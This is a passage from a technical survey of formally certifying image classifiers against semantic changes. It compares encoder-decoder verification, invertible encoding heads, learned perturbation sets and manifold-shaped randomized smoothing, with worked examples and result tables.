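Diffusion models can also be made invertible. Song and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can replace a diffusion model's random steps with a differential equation that produces the same distribution of images. Each starting point then leads to exactly one image, and solving the equation backwards turns an image into a code. In practice, a computer solves the equation in finite steps, and reversing them does not quite return to the start. For the simple equation dx/dt = x, a step of size h multiplies x by 1 + h, and the corresponding backward step multiplies it by 1 − h. With h = 0.1, ten steps forward and ten back lose almost 10% of x. Smaller steps reduce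 the error, but a verifier would have to analyse more of them. Stable Diffusion and many similar models work on an autoencoder's codes, so even an exact solution would recover only an image that the decoder can produce.

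## Do encoders make the certificate apply to real images?

An encoder e computes a code e(x) for any image x in a single pass. Developers can train one even for a GAN that is already trained. An engineer can then encode a photograph, build the set Z around its code and run the verifier. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) introduces this kind of verification under the assumption that a generator exactly inverts the encoder, which it describes as not very realistic.

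The reconstruction G(e(x)) usually differs from x for two reasons. There may be no code that produces x, so even the best code leaves the representation error. The encoder may also miss the best code, because it makes one quick estimate instead of searching. With the generator whose range is a circle, the real point (1.05, 0) is 0.05 from the nearest generated point, which has the code 0. If an encoder returns 1/24 instead, the reconstruction is 0.27 from the real point. A search that starts from the encoder's estimate could reduce the distance to 0.05 but no further. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for finding codes, reports that research on GANs is moving towards this combination, since encoders are fast and searches are more accurate.

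### Three weaknesses of encoder-decoder verification

Hanspal and Lomuscio criticise proofs that run from a code through a decoder and then the classifier. Their first objection is that the encoding may be loose or incomplete, so Z may include too much or too little.

The steering study by Parameshwaran and Wang could have both problems. They argue that every code in the convex region for a steering action decodes to an image that calls for that action. But their autoencoder is trained without the steering actions, so nothing guarantees that a code halfway between two others decodes to such an image. They also leave out codes more than two standard deviations from the group's average, which may exclude unusual views of the road. They enlarge the region slightly to allow for such cases.

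The second weakness is that the result depends on the quality of the reconstructions. If the decoder leaves out a detail, such as glasses, the proof becomes too easy. The decoder can also make the proof fail by blurring a photograph that the classifier would otherwise label correctly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that such a failure can at least show where the generator needs more training data.

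The third weakness is the amount of computation required, because the verifier has to track Z through the decoder as well as the classifier. For most methods, this computation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons whose behaviour is not fixed across Z.

### Taking the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio propose an alternative that uses the classifier's own features. Write the classifier as f(x) = b(a(x)), where the early layers a turn the image into a list of features and the remaining layers b turn the features into a class. The method has five steps:

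1. Attach an encoding head h after the early layers. It is an invertible network that turns the features into a code of the same length, so e(x) = h(a(x)).
2. Train the head together with a decoder, for example as a variational autoencoder.
3. Encode one or two photographs and choose Z. It can be a segment between two codes, a range along one coordinate or a box around one code.
4. Run Z backwards through the head to obtain a set of features, then forwards through the remaining layers.
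5. If the verifier finds a code that fails, decode it so that an engineer can look at it.

The verifier therefore proves that

b(h⁻¹(z)) is in Y for all z in Z,

where Y contains the permitted outputs. Now take any real image x′ whose code lies in Z. Undoing the head recovers the features of x′, so

b(h⁻¹(e(x′))) = b(a(x′)) = f(x′),

and f(x′) is in Y. The certificate covers the photograph itself, and every other real image with a code in Z, without any pixel margin. The decoder can be as blurred as it likes without affecting this argument.

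Suppose a photograph has the features (3, 1) and its mirror image has (2, 0). Let the head turn features (u₁, u₂) into the code (2u₁ + u₂, u₂), and let the remaining layers compute the score u₁ − 2u₂. The two codes are (7, 1) and (4, 0). Inverting the head along the segment between them gives the features (3 − α, 1 − α), with α from 0 to 1, so the score is 1 + α. The score is positive along the whole segment, and at α = 0 it is exactly the classifier's score for the photograph.

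This method also handles missing detail better. If the early layers discard information about glasses, a face has the same code with and without them. The classifier then gives both versions the same output, so treating them alike in the proof is correct.

Exact arithmetic is again an idealisation. Hanspal and Lomuscio check that a head is invertible to sufficient precision by examining its weight matrices.

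### Results on faces

The main comparison uses a small classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. Each query tests whether the label stays the same along the segment between the codes of a photograph and its mirror image. The table gives Hanspal and Lomuscio's results for 100 queries on 64 × 64 images. The reconstruction error is the root-mean-square error for pixel values from −1 to 1.

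| Method | Activations to analyse | Proved safe | Failed | Undecided | Average time per proof | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s | 0.064 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s | 0.053 |
| Largest decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – | 0.051 |
| Head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s | 0.058 |
| Head, 64 dimensions | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s | 0.042 |
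| Head, 192 dimensions | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s | 0.035 |
| Head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s | 0.031 |

The largest of the three decoders produced the most realistic images, but the verifier could not complete any proofs with it. The earlier worked example used the deeper decoder's error of 0.053, and a pixel certificate there would have needed a radius of 2.9 to reach the photograph. With the encoding head, the photograph and its mirror image need no such radius.

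The method also worked with larger classifiers. With ResNet18, it proved 95 of 100 queries about faces and between 92 and 96 for traffic signs and computer-drawn objects. At 128 × 128 pixels, it proved 95 queries with one head even though that head's decoder had an error of 0.23, about four times that of the small decoder in the table. This confirms that the proof does not depend on the reconstruction, so the decoded pictures don't reliably show what the verifier has certified.

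The classifier is the same in every row, so the heads' higher success rate is not evidence that it is more robust than the decoder tests suggested. At least 29 queries failed with the decoders, compared with 1 to 12 with the heads. Some decoder failures may come from bad reconstructions. Others may be real errors on half-turned faces that the head's segment misses, since a half-turned face doesn't necessarily have features halfway between those of the two photographs.

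The 32-dimensional head is also an easy test because it sits near the end of the classifier, leaving only one layer of 64 activations to analyse. If only linear layers remained, a segment with two correctly classified ends could never fail, because the margin between the two class scores would change linearly along it and be positive at both ends. Attaching the head earlier makes the test more demanding because the proof has to cover more of the classifier.

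### Do real variations have codes in Z?

Hanspal and Lomuscio say that their method does not solve the problem of loose or incomplete encodings, but they offer measurements. For traffic signs, clothing and computer-drawn objects, they could produce the true intermediate images of a change, such as an object at each stage of a rotation. They encoded these images and measured the codes' distance from the certified segment, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions.

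Most distances were low compared with those in an untrained latent space, and further training reduced them. But the certificate still doesn't cover codes that are only near the segment. To cover them, the verifier would have to prove the property for a tube around the segment. This is the same transfer argument, with a margin on codes instead of pixels.

The results for boxes suggest that such a margin would be hard to prove. When every coordinate could vary, the largest box the verifier could certify extended 0.01 in each direction, and it certified boxes of that size for under 10% of queries. By the normalised measure, every code in such a box is within 0.01 of the centre, so an intermediate image at a distance of 0.3 would be thirty times too far away. Hanspal and Lomuscio illustrate the ordinary variations of an image with boxes of 0.1 and 0.3, ten and thirty times as wide as those they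 could certify.

The verifier could prove that the output stayed the same over a much larger range of a single coordinate if training had given that coordinate a meaning. For example, labels can tie one coordinate to glasses, so that 0 means no glasses and 1 means glasses. For many images, the proof covered nearly the whole range of such a coordinate. With more latent dimensions, it became harder to train coordinates to produce distinct changes while keeping reconstructions good, and a separate detector found the intended change in fewer of the decoded images.

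With an encoder of this kind, we can easily measure coverage by encoding held-out photographs and counting how many codes fall in Z, as with VeriFlow's region. The same statistical limit applies. But if Z is a segment or a box of 0.01, the count would probably be close to zero.

### Failures that disappear when decoded

A failed query gives a code that leads to the wrong class. Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded these codes and ran the complete classifier on the resulting images. It still misclassified 34% of the images for CelebA, compared with 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. The CelebA figure is probably based on few cases, because few CelebA queries failed.

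The other failures disappeared because the decoder is not an exact inverse of the encoder. The features that the classifier's early layers compute from the decoded image differ from those obtained by inverting the head. There may be no image that has the features that failed.

A short search from the failed code usually found a nearby code whose decoded image was also misclassified. On CelebA, this search succeeded every time and took a median of 2.75 steps, while a search that did not start from the verifier's result took 174. The verifier therefore helps find errors even when its first example is spurious.

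The same mismatch affects successful proofs. A proof that uses the encoding head concerns the features obtained by inverting the head, so it does not establish that the classifier correctly handles the pictures decoded from Z. An engineer who sees a face turning smoothly in those pictures may conclude that it does. The proof covers the original photograph but may not cover the decoded pictures, and the reverse is true of encoder-decoder verification.

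### Does the classifier set its own test?

With an encoding head, the network under test helps define the images that the test covers, because its early layers compute the codes. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that one can treat the early layers and the head together as an independent encoder. Inverting the head then replaces decoding a code and running the early layers on the result, and requires less computation. On this view, they argue, their method is identical to the usual encoder-decoder approach.

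The argument that f(x′) is permitted whenever the code of x′ lies in Z holds for any early layers and any invertible head. This is a good answer to the worry that the proof is circular, but it leaves open whether Z is a fair test of the network.

Suppose two networks each compute a single feature, use it as the code, and output "cat" when it is positive. If Z runs from 1 to 3, both networks are certified. Both compute the value 2 for a photograph of a cat. Darkening the photograph lowers the feature to 1.5 in the first network, which is still inside Z. In the second, it lowers the feature to −1, so the network no longer outputs "cat", but the certificate still holds because −1 is outside Z. The darkened image is excluded from the second network's test because that network is too sensitive to darkening. A separately trained encoder would give the darkened image the same code whichever network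 was being tested.

If Z were the segment from the photograph to its darkened version, it would expose the error, because one end is the misclassified image. The method is therefore more reliable when an engineer has real examples of both extremes of a change than when Z is a box around one photograph. Coverage also has to be measured again for each new classifier, whereas a separate generator and its coverage data can be reused.

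A separate autoencoder does not automatically avoid this problem. Parameshwaran and Wang say they label their images with the actions of a simulator's autopilot, but their formula for the regions groups images by the tested controller's own output. That formula would put an image in the left-turn group even if the controller was wrong to steer left.

### Better reconstruction or more meaningful changes?

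Another option is to keep the generator but give it a larger space of codes. Researchers have studied this mainly for photo editing, where the user encodes a photograph, changes one thing and decodes the result.

StyleGAN first turns a Gaussian code into a "style code" of 512 numbers, then feeds that code into every layer. Many photographs can't be reproduced accurately from a single style code. The generator can reproduce photographs much better if each of the 18 layers in the 1024 × 1024 version can receive a different style code, for a total of 9,216 numbers. But most of these combinations never occurred in training.

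In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) compared an encoder that could use the larger space freely with one trained to stay close to ordinary style codes. On a photograph of a white horse, the free encoder preserved the saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head, while the restricted one produced a realistic head but copied the photograph less faithfully. They then edited the encoded images and asked 87 people which results looked more realistic.

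| Images | Pixel error: free encoder | Pixel error: restricted encoder | Preferred the restricted encoder's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 0.05 | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.10 | 0.10 | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.11 | 0.16 | 86.5% |

Anyone building a certificate has to make the same choice. In the larger space, the reconstruction is closer to the photograph, so the pixel margin can be smaller. But nearby codes may produce warped cars and unrealistic heads, which a proof over Z then has to cover too. Restricting the codes makes the variations more plausible but moves the reconstruction further from the photograph. Reducing the reconstruction error can therefore make the encoding looser, which links two of the weaknesses of encoder-decoder verification.

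The free encoder's codes are also less reliable. Tov and colleagues generated faces from known style codes and encoded them again. The free encoder's codes were an average distance of 364.5 from the originals, compared with 57.7 for the restricted encoder's. These images were in the generator's range, so the representation error was zero, but a small latent ball around the encoder's code could still exclude the code that had produced the image. An image can have many codes in the larger space, as they note, so a certified radius depends on which one the encoder returns.

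*MambaStyle* (2025) says encoders still struggle to combine accurate reconstruction with good editing, and that methods with a better balance tend to need larger networks. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) uses the smaller space of style codes for its real-time encoder. Chen and colleagues report declining interest in GANs, but find the same trade-off in diffusion models.

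### Encoding photographs with diffusion models

Running a diffusion model's steps backwards gives only an approximate code for a photograph, because an exact reverse step requires the network's noise estimate for the noisier image, which the program has not computed yet. The standard method uses the estimate for the cleaner image instead.

Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, measured the consequences on generated images whose original noise they knew. In smooth areas such as sky, the recovered noise had a standard deviation between 0.34 and 0.87, depending on the model, instead of 1. Neighbouring values were also correlated, and edits made from these codes were less effective. A latent region designed for Gaussian codes may therefore be in the wrong place for encoded photographs.

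They traced the problem to the first few backward steps. Replacing those steps with added random noise removed the correlations without making the reconstructions worse. However, the same photograph can then receive a different code on each run, so a certificate would have to specify the noise or allow for all its likely values.

Some newer methods make every step exactly reversible, often by carrying a second copy of the image through the calculation. *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi, 2026) compared them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The exact methods generally preserved a photograph's background well but followed the requested edit less closely. When the request was unrelated to the original picture, they scored between 11.5 and 22.8 for matching it, while the best nearly reversible method scored 23.7. Barancikova and colleagues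 attribute the failures to numerical instability, in which small differences grow from step to step. This instability would also make it harder for a verifier to bound the output over a set of codes.

Ordinary inversion still makes visible mistakes. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) shows existing methods changing the shape of fruit and the structure of a table, errors that a better choice of time steps corrected. Background reconstruction deteriorated more in models that use only a few steps, which are also the models that would be easiest to verify.

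*SSI-DM* (2026) comes closer to what a certificate requires, because it proves a bound on the reconstruction error that holds with high probability. The method adds a chosen amount of noise to the image before inverting it. But the bound applies to an ideal reconstruction, and the real inversion produces visible artefacts when very little noise is added. An engineer would still have to measure the error of the actual program.

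*ResetEdit* (2026) proposes to avoid approximate inversion by making the original starting noise recoverable from a generated image. This doesn't work for a photograph, which has no starting noise to recover.

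## Can the neighbourhood be built around the real image instead?

An ordinary decoder has to generate the whole photograph from a latent code, and if it leaves out any detail, the certificate applies to its reconstruction rather than to the real image. But in a test for fog or poor lighting, the engineer already has the photograph and needs to generate only the change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, therefore built a generator that takes the photograph as an input.

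### Learning only the change

Their generator g(z, x) combines a code z with a real image x and outputs a changed version of x. It can copy a number plate from x, so the code only has to describe the fog. The perturbation set of x is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Training requires pairs (x, x̃) of an original image and a changed version of it. Wong and Kolter used three collections of pairs. For handwritten digits, a program rotated each digit by up to 45 degrees, rescaled it and moved it within a larger frame. For CIFAR-10, each pair is a photograph and a copy with one of 12 corruptions, such as fog, snow or motion blur, at the highest severity. The third collection pairs real photographs of the same scene under different lighting, taken from a thousand scenes with 25 lighting conditions each.

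They define two properties that a learned set should have. It has the necessary subset property for a pair, with approximation error at most δ, if some image in S(x) lies within δ of x̃. It has the sufficient likelihood property if random codes from the ball give x̃ at least a stated probability density on average. Sufficient likelihood matters for generating extra training images, but a certificate needs the necessary subset property, which is the first transfer condition applied to one pair.

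S(x) need not contain x itself. On CIFAR-10, the generator learned to output only corrupted images, so a photograph's perturbation set may not include the unaltered photograph. This is harmless because an engineer can run the classifier on x directly.

### What the theorem guarantees

The generator is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder. Two other networks, an encoder and a prior network, each output a Gaussian distribution over codes. The encoder takes both x and x̃ as input. The prior network takes only x, so its Gaussian describes the changes that are plausible for that photograph. The model is trained to reconstruct x̃ accurately and to keep the two Gaussians close together. ‖z‖ is the distance from the centre of the prior network's Gaussian, measured in standard deviations.

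The theorem assumes that training has reached two thresholds. The average log-likelihood of x̃ over the encoder's codes is at least R, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians, a measure of how much they differ, is at most ½(K₁ + … + K_k), where K_i limits the contribution of coordinate i. Then some code satisfies

‖z‖ ≤ ε and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ δ,

with

ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + K_k),

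δ = −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α).

Here m is the number of pixel values, r is the radius of a ball containing a fraction 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard Gaussian's probability mass, and B is a factor that approaches 1 as the K_i shrink. δ bounds the squared distance, so the distance is at most √δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. The decoder treats x̃ as g(z, x) plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, so the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared error. The threshold R therefore limits the average squared error to −2R − m log 2π.
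2. If the squared error exceeded this limit divided by 1 − α everywhere within r standard deviations of the encoder's centre, the average would exceed the limit. Some code in that region must therefore do at least as well as δ.
3. The encoder's standard deviations are at most B times the prior network's, and the two centres are at most √(K₁ + … + K_k) apart. The triangle inequality then gives ε.

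For the CIFAR-10 averages, a mean squared error of 0.00057 over 3,072 pixel values adds up to 1.76, so with α = 0.1 the theorem places some image in the set within 1.4 of x̃. The average divergence was 69.3 with about 500 latent coordinates, so ε must be at least 44. Wong and Kolter used a radius of 28, which is too small for the theorem to apply, so their set has to be justified by measurements.

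As the K_i approach 0 and R approaches its maximum, ε approaches r and δ approaches 0. Wong and Kolter caution that real autoencoders may not reach these limits. No autoencoder can reach them for all pairs if a photograph has several different changed versions, because with every K_i at zero, the code would carry no information about which version to draw, and g could not reproduce them all.

The guarantee also applies to each pair separately. Suppose the training pairs show only fog and blur, and a camera then records raindrops on a windscreen. The autoencoder may miss both thresholds by a wide margin on this pair, which makes δ useless. An engineer who has the raindrop pair can compute its loss, but can't use the fog and blur pairs to bound that loss in advance.

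### Average errors and worst cases

Wong and Kolter measured the sets on test pairs by searching the ball for the code whose image comes closest to x̃. The table gives mean squared errors per pixel value.

| Changes | Radius ε | Best code found | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: rotation, scaling, shifting | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10: 12 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Scenes: lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 |

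The digit errors were probably calculated on rescaled brightness values, because with values from 0 to 1 even a blank frame would have an error of only about 0.05. If the CIFAR-10 values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 is a distance of 3.9, about four times the radius at which the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Even with the photograph given to the generator, the pixel margin is still too large to certify.

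These errors are also averages, so a mean of 0.005 could come from zero error on 11 corruptions and an error of 0.06 on the twelfth, which corresponds to a distance of 13.6. Someone who relies on the certificate for snow needs to know the error for snow, preferably its maximum over many held-out photographs.

A small average error over codes does not rule out a very large error at some of them. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero except at a narrow peak of height a, which extends 1/a² on either side of its centre. With a = 100 and the peak at z = 0, the average error over Gaussian codes is about 0.004, but the maximum is 100. A learned set can therefore contain a badly wrong image that random sampling almost never produces, and a verifier still has to prove the property for that image. When Wong and Kolter searched for the worst code on CIFAR-10, they found an average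 error of 0.17, nearly six times the error for random codes. Part of this larger error is legitimate, since a set with both fog and blur must contain images far from any one foggy photograph.

The radius ε is the smallest for which the ball contains the encoder's central code for every validation pair. The CIFAR-10 validation set has 1,000 photographs with 12 corruptions each. By the held-out argument, fewer than about 0.3% of new photographs should have a code outside the ball, with 95% confidence, as long as the photographs and corruptions come from the same sources. Even when a code is inside the ball, the generator may not reproduce the change accurately.

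### Certificates over learned changes

To compute the certificates, Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the codes, with 10,000 votes per image. They report radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images, respectively. The "new corruptions" in the table are Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, which they left out of training.

| Latent noise | Accuracy, 12 corruptions | Accuracy, new corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
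|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% certified at radius 2.7 equals the accuracy on unaltered photographs with the same noise. That would be right only if every correctly classified photograph had a certified radius of at least 2.7, so the figure may be a copying error. At radius 3.9, the best certified share is 39.4%, while an adversarially trained network withstood an attack of that size on 66.1% of images.

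Even a small radius has some practical use, because some corruptions lie closer to the centre than others. A radius of 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog and snow. A certificate at 3.9 therefore covers most generated versions of the milder corruptions.

For lighting, the task was to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic. At a radius of 7.35, which contains half of the lighting codes, 12.4% of pixels were certified. The task is hard even without a certificate, and the same model labelled only 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting.

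The noise reaches far outside the learned set. With about 500 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 3.19 has a typical length of about 71, while the set ends at 28. Most of the votes therefore come from codes on which the generator had little or no training. This may explain why nothing was certifiable at 10.2, but it does not invalidate the certificate.

A more serious difficulty is that computing the certified vote requires the original photograph. Suppose fog with code c turns x into x̃. The certificate covers the vote over g(c + noise, x), but a system on the road receives only x̃ and would have to vote over g(noise, x̃). The two votes agree if changes add up, as with pixel noise, where g(z, x) = x + z. But adding learned fog to an already foggy photograph generally gives a different image from applying the combined code c + noise to the original.

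Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying the original classifier on every image in S(x), with no vote. They trained a separate generator for each kind of change and tested 100 correctly classified images at each latent radius. The table shows how many they could certify within 20 minutes per image.

| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
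| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10: Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These radii are small. If a generator had a single latent coordinate with a standard Gaussian distribution, a radius of 0.1 would contain 8% of random codes and one of 0.5 would contain 38%. These shares shrink with each additional coordinate, so the proofs for shear and rotation cover only a small part of what the generator learned.

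Wu and colleagues could also certify more images after training the classifier on the learned changes. At a shear radius of 0.1, they certified 86.6% of images for a classifier trained this way and 62.4% for an ordinary one.

### Shaping the noise with neighbouring photographs

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use no generator at all. They estimate plausible changes from photographs that resemble x:

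1. Find the 500 training images nearest to x by pixel distance.
2. Compute the principal directions u₁, u₂, … in which these neighbours vary, and the variance λ_j along each.
3. Add random noise to x along these directions, with standard deviation σ√λ_j along u_j.
4. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the majority vote.

Dividing the coordinate along each direction u_j by √λ_j makes the noise equal in all directions, so the usual smoothing formula gives a radius r. In pixel space, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ_j from x along each u_j. There is no representation error because the region is centred on the real photograph.

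Their main test uses a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA faces. They certified the correct answer for 92% of 100 test images, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, both at a noise level of σ = 0.5. With so few images, the 92% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but tests on up to 1,000 images showed a similar difference. The classifier's accuracy without noise is also 92%. Ordinary smoothing did worse mostly because its noise made the classifier label nearly every face "not smiling".

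The method also works on a network's internal features. With an ImageNet classifier that uses a list of visual concepts, Niazi and colleagues certified 63.8% of images at σ = 0.5, while ordinary smoothing certified none. That certificate covers changes to the list of concepts, and linking those changes to changes in photographs would require further evidence.

### Equal noise levels, unequal noise

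The images have 150,528 pixel values, and ordinary smoothing adds noise to all of them. At σ = 0.5, this noise has a typical length of 194, compared with about 30 for the noise from the neighbours' directions. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which they gave two simpler kinds of noise the same length as their own.

| Noise | Length at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 1 |
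|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 194 | 45% | 45% |
| Ordinary, shortened | 30 | 80% | 47% |
| Equal in all of the neighbours' directions | 30 | 89% | 82% |
| Scaled to the neighbours' variation | 30 | 91% | 86% |

At σ = 0.5, shortening the noise accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points between the first and last rows. Restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions adds nine points, and scaling it adds two, equivalent to two photographs. The restriction matters far more at σ = 1, where it raises the certified share from 47% to 82%. Niazi and colleagues are right that the directions help, but the headline comparison at σ = 0.5 overstates how much.

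These percentages also count every certified image, however small its region. To compare robustness, we would need to know how much of the real variation the regions contain.

### How far does the ellipsoid reach?

With 100 unanimous votes, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.75, and the average in the experiment was 0.68. The neighbours themselves provide a yardstick. An image has far more pixel values than there are neighbours, so 500 photographs normally vary in 499 independent directions. After each direction is rescaled by its standard deviation, every neighbour lies at the same distance from their average,

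√(499²/500) ≈ 22.3,

and any two neighbours are √998, or about 31.6, apart. These distances depend only on the number of neighbours, whatever the photographs show. A region of radius 0.75 can therefore contain at most one of the 500 neighbours, and will normally contain none. A real face differs from the average by about one standard deviation in each of 499 directions at once, whereas the certificate allows 0.75 standard deviations in total.

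The images inside the ellipsoid are also not quite like new photographs, because each one is x plus a weighted mixture of differences between neighbours. This can change skin tone convincingly, but it turns a head by fading one picture into another, which produces the double exposure that generators avoid. Niazi and colleagues show examples in which smiles, eyes and hair change coherently, but say the method suits aligned images such as CelebA faces better than ordinary photographs, in which objects appear at different positions.

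The ellipsoid is flat as well. It extends in about 500 of the 150,528 dimensions and has no thickness in the others, so sensor noise alone moves an image out of it. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove a general certificate for noise of unequal size in different directions. If a matrix A turns equal noise into the unequal noise, the certified changes d are those with

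‖A⁻¹d‖ ≤ R.

The matrix must be invertible, which requires some noise in every direction. If it isn't, a small amount can be added to its diagonal. The largest pixel ball inside the region has a radius of R times the smallest noise scale, which is zero for a flat ellipsoid.

Covering sensor noise here would take so much added noise that no picture would remain. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves an image of this size by 3.9. With 100 votes, the certified thickness is at most 1.5 times the standard deviation of the added noise, so covering that movement would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

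Niazi and colleagues prove that the ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as data accumulate, if the photographs lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions and the neighbours are close enough for the surface to look flat. They estimate the relative error as growing with

√(m/k) + (1/τ)(k/n)^(1/m),

where k is the number of neighbours, n the number of training images, and τ is larger for a less curved surface. More neighbours reduce the first term and increase the second. With 200,000 photographs, 500 neighbours and m = 20, the factor (k/n)^(1/m) is 0.74, so the "nearest" neighbours would be almost as far away as typical photographs.

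The certificate remains valid even if the estimate is poor, because the smoothing formula works for any fixed noise shape, but the ellipsoid then describes real variation less well. If the neighbours lack some feature, the ellipsoid will probably lack it too. Niazi and colleagues tested this by leaving all faces with a given attribute out of both the training data and the neighbours, then certifying faces that had it. The certified share fell most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the attribute "no beard".

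### When the noise shape depends on the input

The certificate holds only if the noise shape stays fixed while the image changes. Suppose a system certifies a photograph x and later receives a slightly different photograph x′ from inside the ellipsoid. If it repeats the procedure, it finds the 500 neighbours of x′, computes new directions and takes a different vote. The certificate covers only the vote that uses the directions of x, and the system has no way to determine that it should use them.

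*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample to a method that chooses the noise level separately for each input. At the point (50, 0), the method computes a certified radius well above 50. At (0, 0), which lies inside that radius, it can choose a much lower noise level, and the vote goes to a different class. The certificate is therefore false for the system as a whole. One remedy is to store each certified region and reuse its answer for later inputs that fall inside it, but then the answers depend on the order of the inputs.

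Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found a remedy that needs no memory. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball. A first smoothed network selects the level from a short list and certifies that the selection stays the same within a radius R₁. A second classifies the image with that level and certifies its answer within R₂. The combined system's answer stays the same within the smaller of the two radii, and the two error probabilities add up. The extra network adds about 60% to the computation for each classification.

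Their theorem covers the size of the noise but not its shape. The same reasoning should apply to a short list of shapes, such as one for each cluster of similar faces. The approach would work poorly if each image had its own list of 500 neighbours, because a tiny change to the image can replace the last neighbour on the list. The first network would also certify an ordinary pixel ball, so the combined certificate would cover only the part of the ellipsoid inside that ball.

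### Pairs or neighbours?

| | Learned set, exact proof (Wu and colleagues) | Learned set, vote (Wong and Kolter) | Manifold smoothing (Niazi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Pairs that show the change | Pairs that show the change | Many similar images, no pairs |
| Certified region | Generated versions of x | Generated versions of x | Flat ellipsoid around x |
| Includes x itself | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
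| System covered | The original classifier | A vote that needs x and the code of the change | A vote with the noise shape of x |
| Strength | Proof | High confidence | High confidence |

Paired images make the certificate more specific, because an engineer who collects the same scenes with and without fog decides what the code should represent. The neighbours of a face, by contrast, mix changes of expression with changes of identity. This is harmless for smile detection but not for face recognition, where the answer should change with the identity.

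Pairs are also the best available test of either method, even when training does not require them. The lighting collection contains real second photographs of each scene, and Wong and Kolter's error of 0.006 is an average distance to such photographs. The same test could be applied to an ellipsoid by photographing a person twice and measuring how far the second picture lies from the region around the first. That distance would include the effects of sensor noise, small camera movements and any other variation that 500 other faces cannot supply.
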